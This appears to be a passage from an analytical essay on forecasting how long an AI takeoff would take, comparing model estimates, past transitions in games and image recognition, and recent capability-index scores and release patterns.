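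Most forecasts have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

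This is a good reason to give less weight to forecasts that predict a slowdown simply because rapid progress seems unlikely. But those 18 months came before AI could do all AI research, so they don't test forecasts of what happens afterwards. A forecaster could have underestimated recent progress and still be right that r will soon fall below 1.

### Comparing the durations

The table gives each model's central estimate for the part of the transition it covers. The duration for Davidson and Houlden comes from the run worked by hand above.

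| Model | Start | End | Central duration | Most influential assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff scenario (2025) | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | About 1 year | How much each milestone speeds up research |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI does all AI research | Three more years of ordinary progress | 7 months | The initial speed-up |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings (December 2025) | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | 5 years in the model, 2 years after his adjustments | How fast AI's research taste improves |
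| AI Futures Model, runs matching METR's estimate (November 2026) | AI speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold | Superhuman AI researcher | 3 months | That AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | AI does 25% to 50% of AI research tasks | AI does 99% of them | About 6.5 years | How quickly ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in effective compute brings |

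## Checking an estimate against past transitions and recent model releases

Forecasters can't check these durations directly because no takeoff has happened yet, but they can look at fields where AI has gone from beginner level to better than the best humans, and at how fast general models are improving now.

### Games and image recognition

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, while the highest-rated person, Garry Kasparov, had 2,851. The table also covers Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), ImageNet image classification (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human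 performance range in ImageNet*, 2020) and English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020).

| Field | AI reaches beginner level | AI reaches top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional only) | About 21 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
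| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |

The durations depend on the starting point. An average chess player has a rating of about 1,500, and the best program of 1984 had 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Progress from that program's level to Rybka's took 22 years, less than half the time in the table.

Image recognition has the shortest transition and the least reliable human benchmarks. The lower benchmark, 81%, is the median score of five people who sorted pictures for AI Impacts. The upper benchmark, 94.9%, is the score of one trained annotator. AlexNet passed the lower benchmark in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the upper one in 2015 with 95.5%. A more practised annotator might have moved the end date by years. The test also covered only part of image recognition. AIhub's *Image recognition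 accuracy* (2024) reported that people still did better than object-recognition models in real-world uses.

In some fields, hardware also increased suddenly. Go programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its October 2015 match, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In chess, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of recent gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

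Progress beyond the level of the best people is more relevant to takeoff. Chess programs gained about 58 Elo points a year between 1984 and 2006 and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, so progress slowed only slightly after they passed human level. At 47 points a year, a program that equals the best human player needs eight and a half years to become a 10 to 1 favorite against that player. Progress in Go was much faster. In October 2017, DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. That gain of about 360 Elo points in five months would have taken chess programs nearly eight years.

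People did the research in all these fields. A stronger chess program was no better at writing chess programs, so these cases show how long the transition can take when AI doesn't speed up its own development. If AI had made both research and hardware progress eight times as fast, the transition would have taken under three years instead of 22 in chess, and under five months instead of three years in image recognition.

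The transition could take longer for general ability than for any single field, because different abilities pass human level at different times. Programs surpassed the best chess players in 2006 and the best Go players in 2017. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But developers now improve many abilities at once in the same model, with far larger budgets than chess programs ever had. How long past transitions took is therefore good evidence that a transition needn't be quick, but it doesn't reliably predict the length of the next one.

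### Record scores since the start of 2025

Epoch AI publishes the release date and ECI score of each model. The table lists the models released up to June 2026 that scored higher than every earlier model.

| Model | Release | ECI | Days since the last record | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 2.4 |
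| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 |
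| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 |

A simple way to look for acceleration is to split the period in two and compare the rate of progress in each part. The result depends heavily on which model marks the split.

| Split at | Average days between records | Average gain per record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 59, then 41 | 1.5, then 2.0 | 9.5, then 18 |
| GPT-5 | 58, then 44 | 1.8, then 1.8 | 11.5, then 15 |

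If the models are split at GPT-5 Pro, the intervals between releases are shorter after the split, the score gaps are wider and the yearly pace is nearly twice as fast. If the split is one model earlier, the gaps stay the same size and the pace rises by about 30%. GPT-5 Pro scored about two points below the trend, which makes progress look slow before its release and fast afterwards. Most of the gaps are smaller than the measurement error, which is about three points either way for the newest models in the table.

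By Epoch AI's straight-line fits, these records have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. On this scale, progress sped up once, in 2024, and was then roughly steady until the summer of 2026.

The newest scores may break that pattern. GPT-6 Astra, out by early September, scored 166, about what the line predicted. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives the model's release date as 9 November. For that date the line predicted 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about six points, or five months, ahead of the line and at the top of the range.

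Some of that lead could come from changes in measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September and 162 in a later comparison in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But a shift of about one point would account for only a small part of a six-point lead.

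### The same step on different scales

The size of the gap between two models also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on the ECI and by seven on a coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). On the firm's general index, the two at first performed about equally, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Lee found similar variation within the ECI. Astra has the highest score on mathematics, 170, but it scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

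Scores on Artificial Analysis's index are also hard to compare over time because the firm revises its set of tests, most recently in September 2026. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The ECI is better suited to measuring gaps over two years because it places all models on one scale.

### One company's successive models

Several companies set the records, so the intervals between records can shorten just because competitors release models at different times. Following one line of models avoids this, so the next table uses Epoch AI's scores for Claude Opus, Anthropic's most capable generally available line until Claude Fable 5 appeared.

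| Model | Release | ECI | Days since the last version | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | | |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 | 75 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 111 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 73 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 57 | 3.9 |

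The average interval between upgrades fell from 86 days for the first three to 56 for the last three, while the average gain fell from 4.0 points to 2.2. Progress therefore slowed slightly, from 17 points a year to 14. Anthropic released smaller improvements more often, so someone counting only releases would wrongly conclude that progress had sped up.

Progress between OpenAI's major versions has sped up. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 24 points more, a gain of about 10 points a year. GPT-6 Astra came about 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points more, or about 15 points a year. Most of this increase reflects the change of pace in 2024, since the interval before GPT-5 includes more than a year of the slower trend.

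### Four models in seven weeks

Google has released models even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If each model were a generation, Google's generation time would be about two weeks.

But Neon scored only one point more on the general index than Gemini 4 Carbon, another of Google's recent models (61 against 60). Its main advantages were speed and cost, as it took 21 minutes per task instead of 36 and cost $6.44 instead of $7.76. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google places Neon between Hydrogen, a faster model, and Carbon, a more powerful one. The three models belong to one product family, and nothing suggests that each helped to build the next.

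Google's summer releases show even more clearly that frequent releases can be a misleading sign of progress. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google shipped four small models in that time, while its flagship, promised for June, had still not been released in September. In Epoch AI's data, Google's best score was 154.6 in February and stayed there for six months, despite several new models, before rising to 157.1 in mid-August.

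The opposite error is also possible. GPT-6 Astra came less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as bringing together "years of research" on several stages of training. Neither period is the generation time. To calculate the generation time, outsiders would need to know when companies begin using each model internally, not just when they sell it.

### Task lengths and research taste

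Other measures suggest faster change. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow sevenfold each year. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

One test makes the tasks harder by forbidding models to write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The plausible range is wide, from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra solves nearly all the tasks even under this restriction. The result matters because a model that can do more without writing out intermediate steps has improved in some way other than reasoning at greater length.

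Research taste bears more directly on takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

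At that pace, AI would go from the median researcher's taste to that of the best researchers in under six months, if the best researchers' taste is worth 3.7 times the median's, as in the AI Futures Model. Chess programs took 22 years to go from average to best. The pace and the 3.7 figure come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but even a large error would leave the transition in taste far shorter than the one in chess.

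The main doubt is that the tasks may cover only part of research taste. An earlier study, *LLMs don’t have superhuman research taste*, distinguishes strategic taste (picking a worthwhile problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems, so their result mainly concerns tactical taste. Strategic taste may be improving more slowly. Eight tasks are also too few to represent AI research.

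Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported the eightfold rise in code per engineer and the comparison of research decisions described earlier. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes such a comparison at Anthropic, which used real research sessions and judged whether the AI or the researcher proposed the better next step. It gives Claude Mythos a win rate of 60%, slightly below the 64% that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These rates correspond to odds between 1.5:1 and 1.8:1, or a lead of 70 to 100 Elo points. This is much smaller than the 2.3-fold efficiency gain might suggest, but it applies to single steps, and slightly better choices at many steps could add up to a large difference by the end of a project.

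### Fast progress without self-amplification

Rapid progress can come entirely from growing inputs. Suppose r is 0.8, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, and a company triples its research effort every year. Its algorithmic efficiency then grows 2.4-fold a year. If the company starts raising its research effort sixfold a year, efficiency growth climbs towards 4.2-fold a year, and the doubling time falls from more than nine months to less than six. An outside observer would see progress accelerate. But if the company stopped adding people and chips, each doubling would take longer than the last.

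AI progress sped up in 2024 with little help from AI itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on the ECI, where the pace rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons, where it rose by 40%. At that time, AI had little measurable effect on researchers' productivity. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can bring rapid gains while spending on it is still low and easy to multiply, but progress may slow once that spending is a large share of the budget.

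A test that compares only the pace before and after some date can't separate these causes. Anthropic looks for acceleration this way, using a version of the ECI. Notes on its method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, report that the later slope was 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one. Even the higher figure could have a cause other than AI assistance.

The reverse is also possible, because AI progress could become self-amplifying before anyone noticed. Burtsev gives a formula for how fast a small gain grows when the reproduction number R is close to 1:

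growth rate ≈ h × (R − 1) / (1 + h × R × delay)

Here h is the rate at which rising difficulty lowers research productivity at the current pace of progress. Suppose the delay is six months and rising difficulty alone would cut productivity by two-thirds each year, which makes h about 1.1. With R at 1.1, a small gain then grows by only about 7% a year and takes ten years to double. Ordinary changes in spending would hide an effect this weak. More staff and chips would speed up overall progress, but in Burtsev's basic model they would not change R.

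Full automation, which Favaro and Clark require before they call a process recursive self-improvement, is not a reliable sign either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fully automated process can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Their test is whether growth speeds up while outside inputs stay fixed.

In principle, a company could run that test by giving a fixed team a fixed stock of chips and recording how long each doubling of efficiency took. The team would have to train its own successive AI models on those chips, because using models from the rest of the company would let it benefit from the company's growing inputs. No company is likely to set aside its best researchers and chips for long enough.

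Measuring the parts of the loop separately is more practical. Burtsev would need to know, over several development cycles, how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, what share of that gain reaches the next model, and how much harder the next improvement is. Cunningham and colleagues made an early attempt at part of this calculation, estimating 9% more research effort per ECI point, against a threshold of 15%.

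A shortage of chips or money might also provide useful evidence. If leading companies' computing power and staff grew much more slowly for a year or two while the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year or more, growth in those inputs would be a much less convincing explanation for the rise. AI assistance would then be the most likely explanation, unless researchers had also found a major new method.

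### Which way recent forecasts were wrong

Most of the forecasts Todd scored in October 2026 underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

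The second error looks larger than it was because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a modest underestimate of ability can produce a very large error in the middle of the range. Errors in forecast dates are easier to interpret. The researchers who tested Astra without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes about four years early.

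Some forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Google's missed June date fits that pattern. By July, measurable progress was at about 75% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario.

A forecaster correcting a forecast that was too low needs to know whether the level or the rate was wrong. Suppose a transition covers 30 ECI points. If Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump of six points and progress continues at 14 points a year, the transition starts and ends five months earlier than expected but still takes a little over two years. If the pace has doubled to 28 points a year, the transition takes 13 months. One model release isn't enough to tell which case is true, but after six months the two would differ by seven points, which is more than the usual measurement error.
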